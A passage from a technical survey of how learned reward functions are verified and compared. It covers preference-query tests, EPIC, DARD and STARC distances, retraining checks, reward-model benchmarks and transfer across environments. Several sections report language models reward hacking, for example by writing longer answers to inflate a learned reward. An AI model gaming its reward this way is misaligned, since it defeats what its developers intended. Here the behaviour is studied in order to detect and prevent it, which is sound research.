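An environment with 20 states, 4 actions and one optimal action per state produces 60 inequalities, but many are usually redundant. In the car park example, a junction where the driver chooses between the near and far car parks would add n > f, which already follows from n > m and m > f. Brown and colleagues remove redundant inequalities with linear programming. For each inequality, they minimise the left side over weights that lie within fixed bounds and satisfy all the other inequalities. If the minimum is zero or more, the tester can drop that inequality.

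The tester doesn't need to see the weights. Brown and colleagues describe four kinds of query that are enough for the test:

- **Weights.** The tester puts ŵ straight into the inequalities.
- **Rewards of individual states.** If there are k features, the rewards of k states with linearly independent features determine ŵ.
- **Values.** The Bellman equation gives the reward of a state as Q*(s,a) minus the discounted expected value of the next state, with both computed under R̂. The tester can then solve for ŵ as before.
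- **Preferences between trajectories.** Each answer shows which side of a plane ŵ lies on, so the tester needs one well-chosen question for each remaining inequality.

Two preference questions are enough for the cleaning robot: is cleaning forever better than waiting forever, and is it better than going back and forth? The returns from the dock are l + c for cleaning, 2w for waiting and (4l + 2b)/3 for going back and forth, so the answers determine whether the two inequalities above hold.

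### Why watching a policy act is not enough

If a robot is a black box, the tester can put it in a state and see which action it takes, but can't ask about its rewards, values or preferences. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of these action queries can certify a black-box policy.

For example, suppose a driver with a randomised policy has a one in a thousand chance of taking the dangerous ford at each river crossing. A tester who watches a thousand crossings has a 37% chance of seeing only safe ones, and however many more the tester watches, a driver who takes the ford rarely enough could still go undetected. (A deterministic policy in a small finite environment is an exception, since the tester could check every state once.) The preference questions avoid this problem by assuming that the robot is rational, so one answer about its reward constrains its behaviour in many states,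 whereas one observed action may not constrain its behaviour in any other state.

### The gridworld and driving experiments

Brown and colleagues tried exact tests and less demanding heuristic ones in a wide range of gridworlds. Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022) rebuilt the method from scratch in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification* and extended it to more actions and to rewards that aren't linear in the features. They report high accuracy with few questions, and low rates of both false passes and false failures.

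The driving experiments address a harder problem, in which a person has values but no explicit reward function. The person's preferences between driving trajectories can then serve as the test. One of the driving tests needed only six questions. In a pilot, a test built from the researchers' own preferences was 72% accurate, which is too low for it to be the only check on a reward that will control a car. The pilot is also weak evidence about the general public, because the people answering had designed the method.

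### Where ties break the test

The lemma is false when the true reward has certain ties. Suppose a driver at a fork can go to a beach or a junction. From the junction, the driver can go to a quarry or a dump. The driver collects the reward of a place on arrival, and γ = 0.9. The driver likes the beach and is indifferent to the quarry and dump, so the true weights for quarry, dump and beach are (0, 0, 1).

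At the fork, only the beach is optimal. At the junction, both roads are optimal because both are worth nothing, so the junction contributes no inequality. The only inequality compares the beach with turning towards the junction and then doing what the expert does there. If the expert splits evenly between quarry and dump, it is

0.9 × (beach weight) > 0.81 × (average of the quarry and dump weights).

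The learned weights (−10, 10, 1) pass, because 0.9 is greater than 0. But a driver who optimises them goes to the dump instead of splitting evenly at the junction, because the dump is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and the beach is worth 0.9. This policy loses all of the true reward.

The proof of the lemma overlooks switches between tied actions. The inequalities guarantee only that the expert can't do better under R̂ by switching to an action that is suboptimal under R*, but the proof concludes that the expert's policy is optimal under R̂. Here, always choosing the dump at the junction improves on the expert's policy under R̂, which makes the junction attractive from the fork.

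Choosing a different optimal policy for the comparison doesn't help. If the expert always takes the quarry road, the weights (−10, 10, 1) still pass. If the expert always takes the dump road, those weights fail, but (10, −10, 1) passes and sends the driver to the quarry.

Ties are harmless if the tied actions lead to identical feature totals, because no weights can then separate them. They cause a problem when the feature totals differ but happen to be worth the same. Such ties almost never occur if a researcher draws the true weights at random from a continuous range, so randomly generated experiments are unlikely to reveal the flaw. Ties of this kind are more likely with real people, who don't care at all about many features of the world. The summary of the reproduction doesn't mention the problem, and nobody appears to have published a correction.

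The test can also reject a reward that would be safe. When the true rewards for Left, Middle and Right are (1, 1, 0), the inequalities require Left and Middle each to have a higher learned reward than Right. The learned reward (2, −2, 1) fails because Middle is below Right, but containment still holds because its only optimal route, Left, is also optimal under the true rewards. This is consistent with the lemma, whose condition is sufficient but not necessary.

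If each state has exactly one optimal action under R*, the test is exact, meaning that the weights pass if and only if containment holds in the strict sense. If the weights pass, every action other than the expert's is strictly worse under R̂, so no switch of action improves the expert's policy and it is the only optimal one. Conversely, if strict containment holds, the expert's policy must be the only optimal one under R̂, so every other action is strictly worse and all the inequalities hold.

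With ties, a small addition turns the half-space test into an exact test for equality. The tester also requires

ŵ·[Φ(s,a) − Φ(s,a′)] = 0

whenever a and a′ are both optimal in s under R*. Switching between tied actions then changes nothing under R̂, which repairs the proof. The expert's policy is optimal under R̂, and the optimal actions are the same under both rewards. If equality holds in the first place, all of these conditions are met. In the beach example, the extra condition makes the quarry and dump weights equal, so (−10, 10, 1) fails.

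A tester who knows both rewards can check containment more simply by computing Q* under R̂ and confirming, in each state, that every action optimal under R̂ is also optimal under R*. This test is exact with or without ties. It requires solving the environment for each learned reward, whereas the half-spaces are computed only once and can be reused for any number of robots.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

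Pass-or-fail tests don't show how bad a failure is. A distance between R̂ and R* is more informative if it bounds how much true return a user could lose. Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't do this, because doubling a reward changes its values but not its optimal policies. Three distances handle this by standardising the rewards first.

**EPIC**, or Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, comes from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It removes potential shaping by replacing R(s,a,s′) with

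R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)],

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. If shaping has raised or lowered the reward through Φ(s) or Φ(s′), the averages contain the opposite change and cancel it. EPIC then measures the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

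Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of a policy optimal under R̂ is at most

16K ‖R*‖₂ · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R*‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K is large if the optimal policies visit transitions that the coverage distribution rarely includes. The bound shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but it is often too loose to give a useful numerical limit. With 20 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, K can be as large as 1,600. At that value, if the true reward has size 1 and entries between −1 and 1, the distance must be below about 0.0001 for the bound to rule out the worst possible regret.

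**DARD**, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, addresses a weakness of EPIC, whose averages include impossible transitions such as teleporting across a maze. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) replaces these with transitions from a model of the environment. The distances still mostly predicted policy return when accurate learned models were used in place of the true one. DARD is sensitive to noise when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, and it has no regret bound.

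**STARC**, or Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*. One version starts by choosing any fixed policy π and replacing the reward with

R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′) − V^π(s).

A STARC distance can compare two rewards in three steps. The first replaces each reward with its advantage function, Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), which is the gain or loss from taking action a once in state s instead of following π. The second divides each result by its norm, and the third measures the distance between the two standardised rewards. As an earlier section described, STARC distances bound the worst loss in true return from both sides, up to constants. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC has neither bound in this form. Its upper bound depends on the size of the reward, which can be very large even when the policies' returns barely differ,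 and the EPIC distance can be positive for two rewards that rank all policies identically.

The cleaning robot example shows that none of these distances measures containment. In the table, π is "leave, then clean forever", and the rewards are listed in the order wait, leave, clean, return. The last column gives the largest possible loss in true return from switching from π to a policy that is at least as good under R̂, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

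| Reward | STARC distance from the true reward | Optimal policy | Its true regret | Worst loss from any such move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 3, 0), the true reward | 0 | clean | 0 | 0% |
| (1.51, 0, 3, 0) | 0.11 | wait | 1 | 34% |
| (4, 10, 0, −6) | 0.66 | clean | 0 | 89% |

The second reward is close to the true one but makes the wrong policy optimal, while the third is much further away and makes the right policy optimal. The distance is still useful, because an optimiser that stops early can lose far more under the third reward. A user with a reliable optimiser should check the optimal actions directly, and a user with an unreliable one should give more weight to the distance.

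Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with the regret of optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version above. Changing how the STARC version measures length and distance raised its correlation to 0.873. A poor choice of these measures, combined with EPIC's way of removing shaping, reduced the correlation to 0.052, so the choice of measures matters at least as much as the choice of method.

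Estimates from samples can also be badly off in larger environments. In a simulated robot arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped version of itself. The true distance is 0, but the estimate was 0.90, because noise adds to the estimated distance instead of cancelling out. The estimates still ranked the shaped reward closest to the original, followed by a reward with a second target, a random reward and the negated reward. They are therefore more useful for ranking several learned rewards than for applying a regret bound to one.

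### What a distance misses

A distance covers only the transitions that the tester samples. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated maze where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They designed one reward, called Mirage, to make such measures fail. It matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives the EPIC distance under two coverage distributions and the true return of a new policy trained on each reward.

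| Reward | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, random and expert behaviour | True return of a new policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned by regression on true rewards | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, reward depends on the state | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| The same, reward depends on state and action | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
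| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

When coverage comes from random behaviour, Mirage has a smaller distance than any of the learned rewards, but a policy trained on it does about as badly as one trained on the worst of them. The distance is small for the same reason that low test error can coexist with high regret. Adding expert behaviour reveals the problem with Mirage, because trajectories from the mixture often get around the wall and then wander away from the goal.

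Measuring a distance also requires a reward to compare R̂ with. Gleave and colleagues suggest spending heavily once on a good proxy for the true reward, for instance from a very large set of human judgements. By the triangle inequality, the distance from R̂ to R* is at most the distance from R̂ to the proxy plus the distance from the proxy to R*. The second distance is unknown unless there is a separate bound on it. They also suggest learning several rewards with different methods or data and looking for clusters, since a large cluster is more likely to be right. Agreement is reasonable evidence against random errors, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake that all the methods share. For example, methods that attribute preferences to immediate reward could all converge on the same reward for lingering at an instrumental goal.

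### Training a new policy from scratch

Many algorithms train a policy and a reward together, and researchers often judge the reward by how well that policy performs, which can be very misleading. In the maze, the policies trained alongside the two adversarial rewards had true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, close to the best possible. New policies trained on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The finished rewards were adequate in the parts of the maze the original policies visited, but not in the parts an untrained policy visits first.

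McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, propose testing a learned reward by freezing it, training a randomly initialised policy on it, and evaluating that policy under the true reward. They call the new policy the relearner and the original policy, which generates the behaviour that judges compare, the sampler.

Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. A synthetic judge made 2,000 comparisons in each run, and the researchers varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward. When the samplers trained longer between rounds, their true returns went up but the relearners' went down. Choosing a setting by the samplers' returns alone would have selected the worst rewards for training a new policy.

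McKinney and colleagues suspect that the data are the cause. A well-trained sampler produces mostly good behaviour, so the judge sees few examples of the transition from bad to good, and the learned reward guides an untrained agent poorly. When the sampler had less training, the comparisons covered the whole range from bad to good behaviour.

A second experiment, in a 20 × 20 grid with two rooms, shows a different cause. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The samplers spent most of their time there, so the data included little from the outer room, and a single neural network sometimes assigned spuriously high rewards to places in it. With the single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. Averaging five networks reduced these false rewards, and every relearner then did at least as well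 as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network as with five, so the difference appeared only after retraining.

These environments are simple, and McKinney and colleagues caution that the same remedies may not work at a larger scale. They also found that in one small gridworld, longer training increased the EPIC distance from the true reward without making relearners worse. The two kinds of check can therefore give conflicting results, as they do for the cleaning robot.

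The length of training also matters in the check. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repaired rewards using feedback, then retrained policies on them with new random seeds. The new policies were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training lasted much longer than it had during the repair. A user should run the check for at least as long as they plan to train, or limit the real training to the length they tested.

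### Looking for a bad policy instead of waiting for one

Retraining shows only the policies that a particular optimiser finds, but containment depends on every policy that is optimal under the learned reward. Suppose the expert goes Left and the learned reward is (1, 0, 1), so that Left and Right tie. If the optimiser breaks ties at random, a test with one retrained policy misses the problem half the time, and a test with ten misses it about once in a thousand. If the optimiser always picks the first of the tied actions, Left, no number of runs will reveal that Right is also optimal.

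In a finite environment with known transitions, a linear programme can search for such policies directly. Among all occupancies whose learned return is within ε of the best, it finds the one that spends the most time on state-action pairs the expert never visits. If that time is zero at ε = 0, every policy optimal under R̂ takes only the expert's actions, and containment follows if the expert is optimal. For (1, 0, 1), the programme returns "always Right". For the interior reward (1, 0.9, 0.9), it finds no problem at ε = 0, but at ε = 0.1 it finds policies that never go Left, which an imperfect optimiser might return. The programme doesn't need R*, although the user may need the expert's help to decide whether the unfamiliar behaviour is bad.

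Judging the new policies is the hard part of any retraining check outside a simulation. McKinney and colleagues could compute true returns, but most users can't, so they have to show the new behaviour to the expert or to other judges. If a judge inspects 300 independent runs and finds no serious mistakes, the rate of such mistakes is below 1% with about 95% confidence, provided the judge would recognise one. Confirming a lower rate takes proportionally more runs.

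Inspecting a learned reward can reveal problems that don't show up in the agent's behaviour. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's output. In one gridworld, the maps suggested that the network had learned a different rule from the true one, although the two agreed closely on the training data. The wrong rule still produced a good policy after the researchers added a second goal, but it would have rewarded an agent for going to an object that destroys the goal. A saliency map suggests what to test, and the researchers confirmed their suspicion by feeding the network new situations.

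### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts a good language model

Retraining a large language model for every candidate reward is expensive, so developers often compare reward models on benchmarks. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as human or AI judges. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce better language models.

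Accuracy doesn't measure the sizes of the gaps between rewards, which matter in training with a KL penalty. If the true rewards of three responses are (1, 1, 0), a reward model that assigns them (1, 1, 0.99) orders every pair correctly but would barely move the language model away from the third response. Accuracy also covers only the responses in the benchmark, and training changes which responses the language model gives (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

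How well a benchmark score predicts a learned reward's performance depends on how the developer uses the reward. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark covering several kinds of task, found that its scores are a good guide to performance in best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and returns the one with the highest learned reward. For reinforcement learning, a high score was necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and the training set-up also mattered.

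Accuracy on typical responses is much more relevant to best-of-N than to reinforcement learning, because best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as before. If a bad response has a probability of one in a million, choosing the best of 16 raises this to at most 16 in a million, however high its learned reward is. In the previous section's example, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty raised the same probability to 99%.

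*RewardBench 2* also advises developers to apply the top-ranked reward model's recipe within their own training set-up rather than simply download the model.

Later studies mostly support this caution. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model using reward models of different sizes. Scores on the original RewardBench generally rose with reward-model quality, but a higher score didn't always lead to better results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of chat responses. Susceptibility to reward hacking, where a model exploits errors in its reward, mattered more. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the language model raised its reward by writing longer answers. With the 72-billion-parameter one, answer length was much more stable, and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher. Coding results differed by less than 1% between the two, so a developer who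 tested only coding would have had little reason to prefer the larger reward model.

*R-Align* (2026) gives a clearer example because it compares two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy. Both are generative reward models, which write out a judgement instead of just producing a number. The researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model under the same conditions. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model kept improving in only one. In the other, its average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks collapsed. Neither the benchmarks nor the reward curve predicted this. One pair of models can't show how often this happens, but it shows that reward models with similar accuracy can produce very different results.

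Reasoning before giving a verdict doesn't solve the problem either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a recent study in which reward models that reasoned first consistently beat answer-only versions on validation tasks, but their advantage shrank and often reversed during training.

A benchmark is therefore useful for discarding poor reward models, but choosing among the good ones requires at least a trial training run. Developers can save the language model at intervals during the run and have people rate each version's responses without seeing the learned rewards. If the learned reward keeps rising while the human ratings fall, the reward model is misjudging the latest responses. Developers can add comparisons of these responses to the data and retrain the reward model. The survey cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeating this retraining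 slowed the decline, though each round helped less than the one before.

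## Using the reward in a different environment

Containment compares two rewards in one environment, and it can fail when the environment changes. Suppose the true rewards for Left, Middle and Right are (1, 1, 0), and roadworks then close Left.

| Learned reward | All routes open | Left closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) | Left is optimal, containment holds | Middle and Right tie, containment fails |
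| (1, 0, 0.5) | Left is optimal, containment holds | Right is optimal, containment fails |
| (5, 5, 2) | Left and Middle tie, equality holds | Middle is optimal, equality holds |

While Left is open, an optimiser using the reward (1, 0, 0) takes neither Middle nor Right, so their relative rewards don't affect its choice. Once Left closes, the optimiser's choice depends entirely on how those two compare, and a driver who always went Left gave the learner no information about that.

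A learned reward that has the same set of optimal policies as the true reward in one environment may not have the same set in another. For example, if the true rewards for the three routes were (1, 0.5, 0), with Left first and Right last, the learned reward (1, 0, 0.5) would have the same optimal policy while all the routes were open. But if Left closed, a driver following the learned reward would go Right, the route with the lowest true reward.

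Even a reward that gives every policy its true return in one environment can lead to a bad policy in another. The cleaning robot's true rewards for waiting, leaving, cleaning and returning are (1, 0, 3, 0), with γ = 0.5. Potential shaping with Φ = 0 in the dock and 4 in the room changes them to (1, 2, 1, −4), and every policy keeps its true return from the dock. Suppose the door then jams, so that a robot that tries to leave stays in the dock. Under the learned reward, trying to leave earns 2 per step and waiting earns 1, so the robot tries to leave forever. Its true return is 0, whereas waiting forever would give a true return of 2.

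### Rewards that depend on the next state

The robot tries to leave through the jammed door instead of waiting because it receives the learned reward for the attempt, whatever the result. If the reward could also depend on the next state, the shaping term for a failed attempt would be 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the robot would wait. But letting the reward depend on the next state creates another ambiguity.

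The driver again chooses between a main road worth 1.2 and a shortcut worth 2 when open and 0 when flooded. This time the driver knows the shortcut floods on only one day in ten, so it is worth 1.8 on average. The driver chooses before knowing whether the shortcut is open, so even a noisy driver's choices reveal at most this average. The table shows three rewards that fit these choices and what they imply for a town where the shortcut floods half the time.

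| Reward if open | Reward if flooded | Average, 10% floods | Average, 50% floods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (true) | 0 (true) | 1.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 3 | −9 | 1.8 | −3 |

The main road is truly better in the second town, but a driver who optimises the second reward takes the shortcut.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity has no limit wherever the transition probabilities in training, P₁, differ from those in the new environment, P₂. For any true reward and any function L(s,a), there is a learned reward that has the same average as the true one under P₁ for every state and action, but has the average L(s,a) under P₂ wherever P₁ and P₂ differ. The proof uses two linear equations for each state-action pair where they differ, one for each average. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

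In the training environment, the learned reward gives every policy the same Q-function as the true reward. Data that can be computed from a Q-function, such as the complete policy of an optimal, Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy expert, therefore cannot distinguish the two rewards. If the transitions change everywhere, even slightly, the learned reward can be arbitrary in the new environment.

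The theorem doesn't limit the size of the rewards, though, and small changes in the transitions require extreme rewards. If floods became slightly more common, at 11% of days, the shortcut would appear to be worth 5 only if its reward were about −30 when open and 290 when flooded. If the learner keeps all rewards between −10 and 10, this change can alter the shortcut's average reward by at most 0.2.

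The theorem also does not apply if the reward depends only on the state and action, because there is then no average to redistribute. Skalse and colleagues caution that this restriction assumes something about the expert that may be wrong, and it is wrong for this driver, who cares about floods. A learner that assigns the shortcut a fixed reward of 1.8 will still use 1.8 in the second town, where the true average is 1.

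Comparisons of outcomes are more informative here, because a judge can compare an open shortcut with a flooded one directly. Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length determine the reward of every transition that can occur in training, so the learned reward also applies in any environment where the same transitions have different probabilities. The comparisons don't constrain the reward of transitions that were impossible in training.

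### Demonstrations from several environments

Demonstrations from more than one environment can also give containment in each of them. Suppose the learner watches the driver again after Left closes, and the driver goes Middle. The rewards (l, m, r) consistent with both demonstrations have l ≥ m ≥ r, and those in the relative interior have l > m > r. The rewards in the relative interior give containment in both environments because the earlier proof applies to each separately.

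Containment also holds if Middle closes instead, although nobody demonstrated that case. The proof works in any environment where the same policy is optimal under every remaining candidate reward, including the true reward R*. When only Left and Right are open, going Left is such a policy. A learner can check this condition without knowing R*.

#### When the learner chooses the tasks

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that faces many tasks with the same person. The person's own reward, θ, depends on the state and never changes. Each task adds a known reward of its own, such as a bonus for parking, and the person acts optimally for the sum. Two candidates for θ have the same optimal policies in every possible task exactly when they differ by a constant. (Doubling θ is not harmless here, because it changes how the person's own concerns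 weigh against the task's reward.)

If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. It fixes the reward of one reference state at 0 and assumes that all the others are between −1 and 1. In each task the person starts in some other state s and can either stay there forever or move permanently to the reference state. Staying is optimal if θ(s) plus the task's reward for s is at least 0. If θ(s) is 0.3, the search goes like this:

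| Task's reward for s | Person's choice | Remaining range for θ(s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | stay | 0 to 1 |
| −0.5 | move | 0 to 0.5 |
| −0.25 | stay | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| −0.375 | move | 0.25 to 0.375 |

The learner sees what the person would do from every state, so it can search all the states at once. It can locate every reward to within 0.01 from seven demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. Amin and Singh's earlier paper, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows how to do the same by changing only the environment, without adding task rewards.

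#### When the tasks come from outside

A learner that can't choose its tasks may never identify θ. If the same task keeps coming back, it learns nothing new after the first demonstration, but it can repeat what the person did. Amin and colleagues limit the number of large mistakes instead. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if that policy would lose more than ε in normalised return.

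The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of candidates for θ and acts optimally for the one at its centre. Each mistake rules out everything on one side of a plane through the centre, and the algorithm then encloses what is left in the smallest possible ellipsoid. If θ has d unknown entries, the number of mistakes is at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε),

whatever order the tasks come in. With ten unknowns and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,065 mistakes over the learner's whole life. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than some multiple of d ln(1/ε), so the dependence on d is unavoidable. The guarantee also requires a person who notices every costly mistake, and who can afford them.

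#### Two noisy experts

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that two maximum-entropy experts can determine the reward up to a constant if they share the same reward but have different transitions or discount factors. Their condition is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent one that a computer can check. For each action a, let P_a¹ and P_a² be the transition matrices in the two environments, and write the block

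[ I − γ₁P_a¹   I − γ₂P_a² ].

The two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix formed by stacking these blocks for all actions has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

An expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping, so a wrong reward can fit two experts only if its error is potential shaping for both. Suppose the learner watches two cleaning robots, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9. If a reward fits both robots, its difference from the true reward must equal both 0.5Φ₁(s′) − Φ₁(s) and 0.9Φ₂(s′) − Φ₂(s), for some potential functions Φ₁ and Φ₂. Let g₁ and g₂ be the differences in potential between the room and the dock under Φ₁ and Φ₂.

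- Waiting and returning both end in the dock but start in different places. The two expressions can agree on both actions only if g₁ = g₂.
- Waiting and leaving both start in the dock but end in different places. Here the expressions agree only if 0.5g₁ = 0.9g₂.

Both gaps must therefore be zero, which leaves only a constant. This rules out (1, 2, 1, −4), the reward that failed at the jammed door. The same argument applies to Boltzmann-rational robots. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, such a robot leaves the dock 85% of the time under the true reward but only 52% of the time under the shaped one.

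Rolland and colleagues found that the rank condition held in all 100 of their randomly generated pairs of environments, each with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held in a 100-cell grid, whether the experts differed in how often their moves went astray or in their discount factors.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward fully when the environment has an exogenous variable, such as the weather. This variable changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. A bonus for every sunny day adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it never affects an expert's behaviour. The bonus also does no harm in a new environment where the agent can't influence the weather, so a user doesn't always need to identify the reward fully.

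Transfer to a third environment requires a weaker condition. Every reward that fits the first two experts leads to the right policy in the third environment if and only if watching an expert there would add no information about the reward. The user can check this by comparing the ranks of two matrices, which depend only on the transitions and discount factors. If the condition holds, the learned and true rewards differ only by shaping in the third environment, so they have the same set of optimal policies there.

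In a windy grid with 400 states, four experts who had each faced different winds were enough to train a policy for any other distribution of winds. A second test used an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. Two experts were not enough to identify the reward, because the matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799. But their data, from environments with volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04, still transferred to one with a volatility of 0.6.

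These results assume that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the rank condition can't guarantee transfer when the learner has only a limited number of demonstrations. The two cleaning robots show why, since the rank is the same whether their discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9 or 0.5 and 0.51. With 0.9, the jammed-door reward fits both robots only if some estimated log-probability is off by at least 0.8, but with 0.51, errors of a few hundredths are enough.

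They therefore replace the rank with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces of higher dimension. If two experts' transition probabilities are different enough by this measure, the learned reward transfers to any other transition probabilities. They also give a condition under which a reward learned from a single expert transfers to an environment that differs only slightly from the original.

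### A guarantee for every environment

A user who doesn't know where the reward will be used may want a guarantee that covers every environment. Brown and colleagues give one for rewards that depend only on the state. If R̂ is within ε(1 − γ)/2 of R* in every state, then R̂ is ε-value aligned in every environment with the same states and discount factor, regardless of the actions and transitions.

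If R̂ is within ε of the true reward everywhere, the earlier bound on estimation error implies that a policy optimal for R̂ loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in true return. This bound doesn't depend on the actions or transitions. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 unit of return, the rewards must agree to within 0.05 when γ = 0.9, and to within 0.005 when γ = 0.99. A policy optimal for R̂ may still not be optimal for the true reward, but its loss stays within the bound in every environment.

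Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester can verify ε-value alignment across all environments with the same states using only two test environments. A simple example shows how two can be enough. Suppose the tester's own rewards are 1 for the beach, 0.4 for the quarry and 0 for the dump, and the allowed error is 0.05. A robot at the quarry can stay there forever or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the beach or the dump.

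- In the first environment, the gamble has a 35% chance of the beach. The robot should stay.
- In the second, the chance is 45%. The robot should gamble.

A robot that passes both tests places the quarry's value between 35% and 45% of the way from the dump's value to the beach's. Adding states doesn't increase the number of test environments, because each one offers a gamble like this in every state. The tester should also confirm that the robot prefers the beach to the dump. A robot that passes is safe in all the environments that the bound covers, though one that narrowly fails might still be aligned closely enough.

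Learning an unknown reward to the same precision takes on the order of log |S| + log(1/ε) policy queries. Verification takes fewer because the tester already knows the correct reward and only needs to check that the robot's reward is neither too high nor too low.

However, the tester must know their own reward in every state and be able to build environments with any transitions they like. They must also see the robot's entire optimal policy in each environment, because a mistake might not show up in a sample of its actions. The robot must make a new plan for each test, using the same reward that it will use later. These requirements are realistic only for a robot that can plan in a simulator.

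For a fixed list of environments, Brown and colleagues suggest combining the half-space tests for all of them. Each test has the problem with ties described in the previous section.

### Planning with the average reward

Often there is only one expert in one environment, and the candidate rewards disagree about what to do in the new environment. No method can then guarantee containment. The user can still hedge by choosing a policy that does reasonably well across the candidates instead of relying on one reward.

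Lazzati and Metelli choose the policy with the lowest average regret over a set of candidate rewards. A policy's regret under a reward is the best achievable return minus the policy's own return. The policy doesn't affect the best achievable return, so minimising average regret means maximising average return. Return is linear in the reward, so a policy's average return is its return under the average reward, called the centroid of the set. The best choice is therefore an optimal policy for the centroid.

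The answer depends on the set. An obvious choice is all consistent rewards with entries between −1 and 1, but this has a hidden bias, because some policies are optimal under a larger share of such rewards than others. Lazzati and Metelli limit the optimal values and shortfalls instead of the rewards themselves, which gives every deterministic policy an equal share. The centroid then has a simple formula:

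| Behaviour model | Centroid, up to scale and a constant |
| --- | --- |
| Exactly optimal | 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others in visited states, 1/A for every action in unvisited states |
| Maximum-entropy | ln π_e(a\|s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | ln π_e(a\|s) − ln of the highest action probability in s |

A is the number of actions, and the last two rows assume the expert visits every state. The algorithm for an optimal expert records which states and actions appear in the demonstrations, fills in the first row of the table, and plans in the new environment with the result. The planning can include constraints the expert never faced, such as forbidden areas.

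The learner needs few recordings. If the expert visits 50 states and each appears in at least a tenth of the recordings, 86 sufficiently long recordings give the exact centroid with 99% probability. With the noisy models, the learner needs more because it has to estimate probabilities as well as identify which actions occur.

The first row is the copying reward with a neutral value for unvisited states. For a driver who always goes Left, it is (1, 0, 0), so it doesn't help choose between Middle and Right when Left closes. The demonstrations treat Middle and Right alike, and averaging preserves this symmetry. The maximum-entropy version fails at the jammed door because that robot left the dock 55% of the time, so pushing against the door earns more per step (−0.59) than waiting (−0.81). As Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge, Fu and colleagues had already found that this logarithmic reward can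 cause errors in new environments.

In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, the expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. In the new environment every action was reversed, so "left" moved the agent right. The centroid policies favored repeating the expert's actions in the states where the expert had taken them. They closely resembled policies designed to match the expert's state-action frequencies, except that they gave all visited states equal weight. Repeating the actions is sensible if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but not if the expert was using them to reach a destination. The method also works only in finite environments small enough to list every state.

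### Minimising the worst-case regret

A more cautious approach is to minimise the largest regret under any candidate reward:

min over π of max over r in C of [max_π′ J_r(π′) − J_r(π)],

where C is the set of candidates and all returns are for the new environment. If C contains R*, the true regret can't exceed this worst case.

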